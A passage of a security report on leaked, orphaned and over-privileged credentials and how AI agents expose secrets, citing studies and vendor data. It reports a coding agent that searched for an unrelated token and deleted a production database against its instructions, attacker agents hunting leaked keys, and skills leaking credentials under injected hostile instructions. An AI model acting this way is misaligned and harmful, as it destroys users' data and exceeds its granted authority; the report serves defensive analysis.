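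A few developers went further and rewrote the repository's history to erase the key, but the hosting site still keeps the old commit and shows it to anyone who knows its identifier.

Hiding or deleting the whole repository does not remove the copies outsiders already have. In the Codatus test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was made private again. Deletion can also delay the repair, because the owner can no longer look up which key leaked. Copies also spread beyond the original site. In Truffle Security's collection, 43% of the AWS keys turned up more than once across repositories, container images and AI training datasets. After CISA took down its contractor's public repository in May 2026, the AWS keys in it worked for another 48 hours, according to the website devtake.

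### Automatic revocation

If outsiders act on a key leaked on GitHub within minutes and owners take days, a person will rarely revoke the key first, but a program can. Truffle Security demonstrated this with a GitHub personal access token, the kind Ana's agent uses to open pull requests. A script used the token every half second. The company then pushed the same token to a GitHub repository where an automated job ran TruffleHog on new code and revoked any working token it found. Twelve seconds after the push, the script's requests began to fail with status 401. Truffle Security says this is faster than every automated scraper in its canary test, and it is also well under the two minutes Cybenari reported for GitHub.

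The demonstration covers a favourable case. The owner had installed the scanner in the repository beforehand, GitHub tokens are easy to recognise, and GitHub lets a program revoke them. Ana's database password has no fixed format and no provider with a revocation service, so the same setup would probably have missed it and could not have revoked it.

Issuers could revoke leaked keys themselves, but many don't. GitHub forwards recognisable tokens to the companies that issued them and, as Truffle Security points out, doesn't require them to revoke anything. AWS attaches a "quarantine" policy that removes some dangerous permissions from an exposed key, and leaves revocation to the customer. In the Codatus test, AWS attached the policy 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure, long after the first outsiders had found the keys. Clutch found that attackers could still misuse quarantined keys. Keys can also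 stay quarantined for years without anyone revoking them. Truffle Security found the policy on 929 of 7,590 working user keys, and 112 of those had a version that AWS stopped attaching in 2023.

Clutch has released a free tool that disables a key as soon as AWS flags it as compromised, without waiting for a person to respond. But Clutch also found that attackers often act before AWS sends an alert, and the tool can't stop them until then.

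Clutch argues that replacing keys on a schedule fails. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, the company says it replaced keys every hour, publicly leaked each new one, and saw attackers compromise them at the same rate. The test shows that attackers can exploit a leaked key within an hour, which also matters for tokens that expire after an hour. It does not show that replacing a leaked key is useless when the replacement stays secret, because Clutch leaked every replacement.

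The main drawback of automatic revocation is that it also stops legitimate programs. GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked secrets in place because changing them could take down running services. If a scanner had revoked Ana's API key the moment she published her script, every program in the company that shared the key would have stopped until someone gave it a new key. Finding all those programs takes time when copies of the key are in several files on several machines.

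Truffle Security accepts that revoking a key can cause an outage, but calls a live production credential in a public repository "worse by every measure". That is hard to dispute for a key that controls a company's cloud account. But some keys can do very little, such as one that can only add data to a single stream, and revoking one of these could do more harm than the leak. Companies can limit outages in advance by giving each program its own key, so that revoking a key stops only one program.

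### The ARTEX case

Attackers have also automated their search for leaked keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who sent AI agents to search GitHub for leaked application secrets. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, explains that a person sets the goal and the agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it to look for secrets by August.

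Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes an agent that searched public GitHub, found an application's secret that still worked, and signed in as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store other secrets. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

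The same article argues that AI agents have changed the time between a leak and its first abuse. The Microsoft case cannot show that, because the five minutes run from the start of the search, and the secret could have been public for years by then. Canary keys on GitHub were already attracting visitors within minutes in 2024. The Microsoft case is better evidence of a short gap between first use and serious harm. Most visitors in the Codatus test only checked a key, which gave an attentive owner some time to revoke it. In the Microsoft case, the search, the sign-in and the start of the theft all happened within five minutes, so an employee warned at sign-in would have had less than five minutes to read the warning, identify the secret and revoke it.

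Five minutes is probably near the fast end. The sponsored article also cites an FBI alert in which some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. But the tool is now widespread. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it. The tool's author has since closed the source code, but Zorz reports that people had already made more than 12,000 copies.

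The consequences went beyond the accounts that the leaked secrets opened. Zorz reports that agents in the campaign stole the contents of key vaults, keys to stored data, and API keys for AI services. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that from 28 October a single internet address was used to sign in to downstream organisations' systems with application credentials that were still valid. If an agent had read a victim's vault, revoking the original secret would close the way in but leave the stolen secrets working, so the victim would have to replace every secret the agent could have copied.

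## Credentials that outlive their owner or purpose

Many credentials keep working long after anyone needs them, though most never leak. An orphaned credential does no damage while it is unused, but a thief who finds one can get into an account that nobody checks and nobody had a reason to close.

### How a credential becomes orphaned

Suppose Ben, who works with Ana, builds a nightly report of ticket sales for a summer festival.

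1. Ben asks an administrator for a service account on the company's cloud. She creates one called "report-export" and gives him a static key. The account's record mentions neither Ben nor the festival.
2. Ben puts the key in his script. He then copies it to a build server, so that the report can run overnight, and sends it to a contractor who is drawing the charts.
3. The festival ends and Ben switches off the report. The key still works.
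4. Ben leaves for another job. The company closes his accounts, but "report-export" is not in his name, so it stays open.
5. Two years later another administrator comes across the account. She cannot tell what would break without it, so she leaves it alone.

Ben's departure set off a routine that closed his own accounts. The personnel department recorded his last day, and the IT department disabled his login, which also shut him out of the services he reached through it. Microsoft calls these routines joiner, mover and leaver processes in its guidance. They start when a person's employment changes, so they miss accounts that no record connects to a person, and no routine starts when a festival report ends.

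### Old keys and unused keys

GitGuardian analysed the issues that its platform for governing machine identities flagged among customers and found that 60.4% were long-lived secrets overdue for replacement. Another 17% were secrets leaked inside the company, 15.6% were duplicated secrets, and 5.2% were public leaks. Because these percentages are shares of flagged issues, they do not show how common overdue secrets are among all credentials.

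Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) is clearer about which accounts it counted. It included only those with at least one active key, and for AWS users with several keys it used the oldest. The data are from September 2026 and cover thousands of customer organizations of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Among AWS IAM users (accounts that a customer creates for people or programs), 30% had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. The share for Google Cloud service accounts rose from about 17% to 29%. For applications registered in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, it fell from about 17% in 2024 to about 13%, possibly because Entra secrets have an expiry date, while an AWS key works until someone disables it.

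The share of accounts with a key more than one year old has changed less. Datadog (2025) put it at 59% for AWS users, 55% for Google service accounts and 40% for Entra applications. The 2026 edition instead gives the share with keys created in the past year, which implies that about 57%, 59% and 34% have older ones. On AWS, then, keys are no more likely than before to last more than a year, but more of them now reach their third year.

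An old credential is not necessarily orphaned, since a maintained job may use a three-year-old key every night. Evidence of disuse is scarcer than evidence of age. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reported that 60% of IAM users had an active key more than a year old, and that over half of those users had credentials unused for more than 90 days. At least 30% of IAM users therefore had credentials that were probably safe to remove, though some of those credentials will have had an owner who forgot about them.

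### Dormant agents

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Arrakis examined thousands of AI agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The idle agents kept their credentials and connections. Across the agents studied, 19% used API keys or tokens that never expired and were embedded in the agents' settings.

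An idle agent can be more dangerous than an idle key. An attacker must find a copy of Ben's old key to use it, but an outsider could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. This is a web address that starts the agent whenever a request arrives, without checking who sent it. Anyone who learns the address can run the agent with its stored credentials without seeing them. The harm depends on what the agent was built to do and whether the request can influence it.

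Hackread's press release *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) applies the 76% figure to AI agents in general, but the study covers only Arrakis customers, and a few of them with many abandoned agents could account for much of the result. Some agents also run monthly or quarterly, and a healthy quarterly agent spends about a month of every three past the 60-day limit, so the 44% is a better estimate of abandonment. Neither figure counts agents without an owner. Arrakis's chief executive told Pogorelec that "in most companies nobody owns it", but that is an opinion, not a result of the study.

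Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* found even more disuse in a narrower group, its customers' "agentic chatbots". Of these, 65.4% had never been used but still had active access. The term covers custom chatbots, such as OpenAI's custom GPTs and Microsoft's Copilot agents, that users have connected to company systems or data. Token Security sells agent security tools and gives no sample size. It also does not separate new chatbots from old ones, and a new chatbot may not have had its first user yet.

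These figures look worse than Datadog's for cloud accounts, but they do not show that agents fall out of use faster, because Datadog counted accounts with keys, Arrakis counted agents, and they used different cutoffs for inactivity. A fair test would track agents and ordinary service accounts created in the same companies in the same month.

### Why agents may lose their owners faster

The main reason to expect faster orphaning is how people create agents. Ben needed an administrator to get his service account, so at least one other person knew about it. Token Security points out that sales, personnel and marketing staff can build a chatbot with access to company systems without involving engineers or the security team. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive compares such agents to orphaned service accounts,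 but says they are harder to see because organizations treat them as quick experiments.

The agents are also spread across platforms. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, another vendor. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median organization had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half of these organizations had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own list of agents and permission settings.

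Many AI agents work through the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them. This sometimes keeps an agent from outlasting its owner's employment. If an employee named Ana leaves, her GitHub token stops working, but an agent that uses an API key or a connection shared by a team can keep working after she leaves. A change of role is harder to catch than a departure. If Ana moves from refunds to marketing, her accounts stay open, and her old agent may keep its access to customers' orders.

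Copying an agent makes ownership even harder to trace. When a colleague duplicates an agent that has an API key in its settings, the copy has the same key. Deleting the original agent leaves the key in use, and revoking the key stops the copy, whose user may never have heard of Ana. Some keys are also created without anyone deciding to create them. Datadog reports that Azure creates long-lived keys by default with each resource in Foundry, the Microsoft service through which programs call AI models, and that 97% of organizations using Foundry leave this default in place.

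In January, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and only 21% said their companies had a formal process for decommissioning agents. While 68% were confident that they could see which agents they had, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. The Alliance treats these last two findings as a contradiction, but a company may be confident because it has recently searched for agents. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

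Central lists of agents might slow the process. Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) describes a catalogue, planned for 1 May 2026, that should show administrators every agent in their organization, including those from other suppliers and those built by staff. Hosted platforms have an advantage over older systems because they can record who made an agent and when it last ran. Ben's script left no such record outside the build server.

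A catalogue helps only with the agents it lists, and coverage still seems poor. In Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), a survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders, only 23% claimed complete oversight of their agents. Rubrik Zero Labs, part of a company that sells data security, thinks the respondents overestimated their oversight.

### Owners, expiry dates and last-use records

The most direct remedy is to assign a person to every credential. Microsoft does this in Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities and requires each identity to have at least one sponsor. The owner manages settings and credentials, while the sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep the agent. This split is useful because the engineer who maintains an account often does not know whether the business still needs it. The administrator of "report-export" could have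 reset its key at any time but had no way of knowing that the festival was over.

Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that when a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager. According to the guidance on joiners and leavers, this happens silently unless the company has set up a workflow for it, so the agent may have a named sponsor who doesn't know it exists. A company that relies on named owners therefore also needs the workflow tasks Microsoft offers, which email the manager and any co-sponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves.

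When access expires by default, it ends even if the owner does nothing. *Control 2.26*, a template for governing agents in Entra, limits how long all but the lowest-risk agents can keep their access and requires a person to approve each renewal with a written business reason. Under this rule, Ben's account would have closed automatically some months after the festival. The weak point is the approval, because a manager who receives forty renewal requests at once may well approve them all without reviewing each one.

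Companies can also stop people from creating keys without an expiry date. Datadog recommends a Google Cloud setting that blocks new service account keys and an AWS policy that blocks the command for creating access keys, but neither removes existing keys.

Last-use records help to find credentials that have outlived their purpose. Microsoft (2026) lists common risks in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and includes ready-made searches for published agents that have been dormant for 30 days, actions that no one uses, and dormant connections that run on the author's own login. Another search finds agents whose owner's account is disabled, which Microsoft classes as orphaned. It would find Ben's agents but not Ana's, because her account is still active after her move to marketing.

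A record of when a credential was last used can mislead reviewers. Markovic notes that when an agent borrows an employee's access, the service's logs show the employee, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the employee or a forgotten agent made the last request. Repeated validity checks by strangers, like those in the Codatus test, may also give an abandoned key a recent last-use date. A reviewer should therefore look at where the last request came from and what it did.

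A gap remains when a project ends but everyone who worked on it stays. Ben's company could have closed this gap by recording the festival's name and end date when it created the account, and by not marking the project as finished until someone had deleted every credential listed under it. This works only if each project has its own credentials.

### When an unused account is not abandoned

The main objection to disabling idle accounts is that one may belong to a rare but vital job, such as an annual tax filing or data recovery after a fire. Disabling that account prevents a possible theft, but the job will fail the next time it runs. If a job runs every P days and the company treats any account idle for more than T days as unused, the probability that it mistakes the job's account for an unused one on a randomly chosen day is (P − T)/P, or zero if T is longer than P.

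| Job runs | 30-day limit | 60-day limit | 90-day limit | 180-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quarterly | 67% | 34% | 1% | 0% |
| Yearly | 92% | 84% | 75% | 51% |

The table lists the limits that Microsoft, Arrakis and Datadog use. All of them are reasonable for choosing which accounts to ask about, but none is long enough to justify deleting an account without asking. Waiting more than a year before deleting accounts would protect jobs that run yearly, but it would also leave every abandoned credential usable for that long.

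Staged disablement avoids most of this trade-off. The company first asks the recorded owner and anyone else who might know whether the account is still needed. If nobody claims it, an administrator disables the account but keeps its permissions and settings. She deletes it only after waiting longer than the longest likely gap between a job's runs, perhaps 13 months. If a job fails in the meantime, she can switch the account back on within minutes. The long wait adds little risk, because a thief cannot use a disabled account. Microsoft says that owners can re-enable an agent's identity in Entra after someone disables it.

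The first step should be to disable a single agent's identity, which tests only that agent. Entra agents can share a blueprint, a common template for their identities. According to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, disabling a blueprint everywhere can break related agents in other organizations.

Staging also assumes that someone will notice the failure and connect it to the disabled account. That is likely for a tax filing, because an accountant will complain when the deadline is missed. But a disaster recovery account may sit idle for years, and its first failure would come during the disaster, when the people who could restore it may be locked out. A waiting period won't reveal that such an account is needed, so the company has to run a recovery drill with the account disabled before deleting it.

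## Permissions that are granted but not needed

A credential can have an attentive owner and be used every day, yet still permit far more than its task requires. Unused permissions don't cause failures, so they can go unnoticed for years.

### The permission gap

The *permission gap* is the share of an identity's granted permissions that it did not use during an observation period. With G permissions granted and U of them used,

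permission gap = (G − U) / G

Suppose the service account in Ana's project holds 40 permissions on the ticket company's database. Over 90 days, the refund software uses three of them: reading orders, reading payments and recording a refund. The gap between permissions granted and permissions used is (40 − 3) / 40, or 92.5%.

As with idle accounts, a short observation period misses rare jobs. If the software also archives old orders every January, a 90-day record from the spring will show the permission for that job as unused. Over a full year, the account uses four permissions and the gap is 90%.

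The gap also gives every permission the same weight. Suppose 30 of the unused permissions only allow reading harmless tables, such as seating plans, and one allows deleting every order. Removing the 30 cuts the gap to 70%, but a thief can still delete every order. It is much safer to remove only the dangerous one, even though that leaves the gap at 92.3%. Even modest accounts can be dangerous. Datadog reported in 2024 that some cloud programs without administrator rights could still reach sensitive data or give themselves more permissions.

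### Cloud accounts

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments and found that identities used 1% of their permissions, while machine identities used under 5%. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities that the company found in its customers' clouds during 2023. It reports that identities overall used 2% of their permissions and machine identities used 3%. The change from 1% to 2% is not evidence of progress, because both reports round heavily and may cover different customers.

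Much of the 98% gap between permissions granted and permissions used comes from full administrator access. In both editions, about half of the identities or more could use every permission on every resource. Microsoft counted over 51,000 cloud permissions in 2023, half of them high-risk. An administrator who used 500 of them would still have a gap of 99%. Each new cloud service adds permissions that these administrators receive automatically, so the gap widens even when nobody grants anything new.

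Dormant accounts also raise the average gap between permissions granted and permissions used, because an account that does nothing has a gap of 100%. Over 80% of the machine identities in the 2023 edition had used no permissions for 90 days. If every identity counted equally, the active fifth could have been using up to about 25% of their permissions. Microsoft also sold a product for removing unused permissions. Its figures are good evidence that full administrator access was common, but weaker evidence of how much unneeded access a typical working program had.

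Newer studies tend to count organizations instead of permissions. Datadog found in 2026 that 14% of organizations ran virtual servers in their AWS management account, up from 9% in 2025. One compromised server there can expose the whole organization. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 18% of organizations had seriously over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services can assume. Tenable sells cloud security and took the figure from its own product's data. An organization with one such role counts the same as one with hundreds, so the 18% gives little idea of how many AI services have too much access.

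### GitHub workflows

Anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories, so researchers outside the security industry can study them. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% had write access to the repository, although they judged that read access was enough for most of what such automation does. The 99.8% mostly reflects GitHub's default, which gave workflows write access and which hardly anyone changed to something narrower. The researchers judged need by a general rule and did not record which permissions each workflow used, and some workflows do need write access.

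GitHub later made its default workflow permissions read-only for code, packages and metadata, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions*. But a workflow that declares no permissions still gets its repository's default, which can include write access to most kinds of content.

Even careful settings leave some excess permissions, because each job in a workflow is a series of steps that share one token. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) analysed 12,915 jobs from popular repositories. It assumed that each job had exactly the permissions its steps needed between them, and counted a job as over-privileged if any step received a permission that only another step needed. By that test, 46.3% of the jobs were over-privileged. A job with one step cannot fail the test, and among the 6,175 jobs with several steps that could be compared, 97% failed. The overall figure is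 lower than the 2022 study's, but this does not show an improvement because the two studies asked different questions.

In one example, a step that lists changed files only needs to read pull requests, but it can also approve them because it shares a token with a later step that posts comments. Attackers exploited shared tokens of this kind in 2026, when malicious npm packages running in one step used the job's write permission to save stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

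### Coding agents

A coding agent's settings can list commands that the agent may run without asking. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) scanned 2,660 public repositories with coding-agent setups in September 2026. In 67 of them (2.5%), the settings pre-approved any shell command or broad use of a program that can run other code. For example, one such entry lets the agent run any Python program. Only 533 setups had settings or hook files, and 12.6% of those contained a broad grant.

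Agent skills can also pre-approve tools, and 101 setups (3.8%) had a skill that did so broadly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that approval ends when the user sends their next message, so it is less of a standing permission. In total, 165 setups (6.2%) had at least one of the two kinds of grant. The study's headline figure of 15.4% is higher because it also counts MCP packages without a fixed version, which are a different risk.

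These counts cover what the files declare. A company policy can override a declaration, and a broad grant is not excessive if the task needs it. The search also favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, and developers may keep their broadest approvals in unpublished personal settings. Broad grants matter for credentials because an agent that can run any command can usually read any file its user can read, including Ana's .env file.

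*SkillScope* (2026) comes closer to measuring excess privilege, because it compares a skill's actions with the user's task. Its breakdown by category implies that about 6,600 published skills behave in over-privileged ways, such as collecting more data than the task required. Most of that behaviour came from the skills' written instructions, so a reviewer who reads only a skill's code would miss it.

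Agents also use excess permissions when they have them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labeling tools with their privilege level often only delayed the choice of a powerful one, particularly after another tool had failed. Labels worked more consistently when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but the paper still recommends limits that the agent cannot ignore.

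| Source | Population | What counted as excess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 edition | Over 500 risk assessments | Permissions not used | 99% of permissions |
| Microsoft, 2024 edition | 209 million cloud identities, 2023 | Permissions not used | 98% of permissions |
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 GitHub workflows | Write access to the repository | 99.8% of workflows |
| Moazen and colleagues | 12,915 GitHub jobs, October 2026 | A step holding a permission only another step needs | 46.3% of jobs |
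| Tenable | Its customers' AWS accounts | Over-privileged roles open to AI services | 18% of organizations |
| Kapner and colleagues | 2,660 coding-agent setups, September 2026 | Broad pre-approval of commands or tools | 6.2% of setups |

### Why people grant too much

Some excess is unavoidable because the available scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope names a type of operation but not the details of the task. Ana's tracker token can read issues, but no scope limits it to the refund bug. Some limits also depend on values nobody knows in advance, as when the task is to pay a quarter of an account's balance.

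Administrators leave old permissions in place, just as they leave old accounts open, because removing them might break something. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes with each new feature and keep those scopes after the feature is removed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers are tempted to give an agent a wide range of tools and credentials at the start because its tasks vary. Together, these permissions can allow actions that no single tool allows. For example, if an agent can read customers' orders through one tool and send email through another, an attacker who influences it can email the orders to a stranger.

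### Narrowing permissions from usage logs

An administrator can use an account's own history to decide what to remove:

1. Record which permission each request uses, over a period long enough to include rare jobs.
2. Combine the permissions from all the runs into a draft list.
3. Ask the owner about jobs that did not run, such as the January archive, and add what they need.
4. Enforce the list and log every refusal, so that someone can quickly restore a permission that was missing.

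Ana's service account would go from 40 permissions to four. The method works well for GitHub workflows, which repeat the same steps. Moazen and colleagues built a system that records the permissions each step uses and enforces the list after a developer has reviewed it. It keeps a separate list for each triggering event because a step's needs can differ between events. For example, the step that lists changed files must read pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but needs no permissions when a push starts it. In their tests, the system removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. It can miss a permission that no observed run used, and then block a later step that needs it. They accept this because the system logs the refusal. That is reasonable for a build job that someone can run again, but less so for an account that restores data after a fire.

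An agent with varied tasks leaves a less complete record. Suppose it has 20 less common permissions and needs each of them in 1% of its tasks, independently of the others. After 100 tasks, the chance that the log has missed a given permission is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the list will lack about seven of the 20. The chance that the next task needs at least one of those is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.37)²⁰ ≈ 7%

After 500 tasks it falls to about 0.1%, so a longer record solves the problem if the agent keeps doing the same mix of work. But if Ana moves the agent from refunds to a new booking system, the old record is of little use.

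A log also records what an agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. If an agent often picks an over-privileged tool, that tool will look necessary in the log. Actions an attacker caused through prompt injection would look necessary too. Moazen and colleagues tell developers to observe only trusted versions of the code, but an agent's choices have no trusted version, so a reviewer has to judge whether each recorded action was necessary.

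Usage logs are therefore suitable for deciding which permissions to remove from an agent with one recurring job. For a general-purpose agent, it is safer to remove high-risk permissions regardless of the log and grant them on request, as Microsoft advises for cloud accounts. A secrets broker could go further and issue permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing those permissions from the task's text.

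### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry). The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the production volume and apparently its backups. On Saturday morning, customers arrived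 at rental companies that could not see their bookings.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data from copies it keeps elsewhere, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's covered the whole account because the broadest option was the easiest to choose. Those limits restrict where a token works, but Crane needed a limit on what it could do. If the domains belonged to production services, a token for the production environment would probably have allowed the same deletion. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth offers finer permissions, and Railway designed that option for outside apps.

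The permission made the deletion possible, but the agent chose to carry it out. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The agent also searched for a credential outside its task. In a later explanation, which Crane calls a confession, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion because the model produced it afterward. There is better evidence for the request and the token's original purpose, because both companies describe the request and Crane made the token.

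A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent chose to do. A more cautious agent would have saved the data that day, but anyone who stole the token could still have deleted it. The token had one fixed job, so usage logs would have helped show which permissions it didn't need. Railway would still have had to offer a way to remove those permissions.

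Railway's API also carried out deletions immediately, while its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, so customers have time to recover a volume even if the token used to delete it had overly broad permissions.

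## How AI agents expose credentials

The PocketOS agent found a token and misused it. Agents can also pass secrets to people who should not have them, often while a task is going as planned. Some of these leaks resemble those of ordinary software, such as a key in a published file. Others happen only because a language model reads and writes text as it works.

### Printed output

Developers often print access tokens and other values while testing a script, then forget to remove the print statements. The values appear on the screen when a person runs the script, but when an agent runs it, the agent's software adds everything the script prints to the model's context so the model can use it to decide what to do next.

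Suppose the script in Ana's pull request skill prints her GitHub token:

1. The script reads the token from the configuration file and prints it in a line of debugging information.
2. The agent's software captures the line and adds it to the context.
3. The software sends the context, including the token, to the model's maker with the next request.
4. The model may repeat the token in a reply, a commit or a comment on the issue.

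By the third step the token has left Ana's laptop, and anyone who can open the saved conversation can copy it. If several people share the agent, any of them can ask it to show the earlier output. After the fourth step, anyone who can read what the agent wrote can see the token.

MCP servers can leak credentials in the same way. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) describes one server whose debug log included the complete bearer token, and another that printed an authentication key as it ran. Anyone with access to the console, the local log files or the company's central logging system can read these credentials.

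Sometimes the agent itself retrieves the secrets. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables and exposed live passwords. This is a single anecdote that relies partly on the assistant's own account.

Agents may also post secrets in public. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) scanned nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that matched API key patterns, though the matches are unverified.

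### The study of 17,022 skills

The best measurements of these leaks come from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They studied SkillsMP, a public marketplace that listed 170,226 agent skills in February 2026, in four stages:

1. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of the total.
2. They searched the instructions and code for credential terms and key prefixes. They kept skills whose instructions told the agent to send, store or log a credential, or contained manipulative language, and skills whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156 skills.
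3. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container (a sandbox) stocked with mock credentials, each marked so that the researchers could trace it. Every skill had three ordinary runs and three in which material it read, such as a web page, contained hostile instructions. They kept a skill if it appeared to leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run, which left 1,427.
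4. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised, and labelled it harmless, negligent or malicious.

The reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They attributed 437 of these (84.0%) to negligence and 83 to malice. Allowing for random sampling error, the same rate across the whole marketplace would mean roughly 4,800 to 5,600 affected skills. The filter is a bigger source of error. It followed credentials only within single Python or JavaScript functions, so it probably missed some leaks. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

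Logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 negligent issues, or 73.5%. That figure counts a skill with many print statements many times, but counting each skill once gives a similar share, with logging problems in 352 of the 437 negligent skills, or 80.5%. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token.

The other negligent leaks are more familiar. In 107 skills, the developer wrote a credential into the published files, where anyone who downloads the skill can read it. Another 77 passed secrets through channels such as command-line arguments, which other programs on the same machine may be able to see. Five left secrets in places such as temporary files and shell histories.

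About 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials had commit messages that mentioned an AI assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials, but they do not report how many of the other skills had such messages. The share may be just as high among those skills, because people who write skills for agents probably use agents to write them.

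The malicious skills were built to steal credentials. One was described as a weather forecasting tool, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker's web address. In 76.3% of all affected skills, both malicious and negligent, the leak depended on both the written instructions and the code, so a reviewer or scanner that checks only one of them can miss it.

### What "exploitable" meant in the sandbox

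Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the leaks immediately exploitable, meaning that 466 of the 520 skills exposed a credential through at least one channel while running. The other 54 contained hardcoded credentials but did not leak them while running. The test used mock credentials that opened no real account, so it shows that a secret could escape but does not show that an attacker could obtain it or do harm with it. The most common channel was printed output, in 394 skills, which an attacker could exploit only with access to the agent's conversation or logs.

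The paper also says that the 466 skills leaked during normal execution. Its own breakdown of the 1,427 labelled skills does not support this:

| When the mock credentials came out | Negligent | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hostile run, and in at most one ordinary run | 237 | 0 | 0 |
| In at least two ordinary runs and a hostile run | 19 | 72 | 0 |
| In at least two ordinary runs, but no hostile run | 181 | 11 | 907 |
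| Total | 437 | 83 | 907 |

Only 283 of the 520 skills (54%) leaked in most of their ordinary runs. More than half of the negligent ones leaked regularly only when given an attacker's text. The count of 466 is also hard to reconcile with the method, because reviewers labelled only skills that had appeared to leak in the sandbox, and that should have excluded the 54 that never did.

The 907 harmless skills show how much the result depends on human judgement. In the sandbox, a skill that sends a key to its intended service looks the same as one that sends it to an unrelated party, so reviewers had to decide which transfers the task required. Their labels agreed closely (mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes the total more credible.

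After the researchers reported the leaks, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are other people's copies of a repository and do not change when the original does. The paper describes these credentials as active but reports no test of whether they still worked.

### MCP configuration files

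A developer can expose a GitHub token by pasting it into an MCP configuration file and committing the file so that colleagues can use the same setup. Everyone who can read the repository can then read the token. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it checked them. The monthly count peaked in August and stayed high for the rest of the year.

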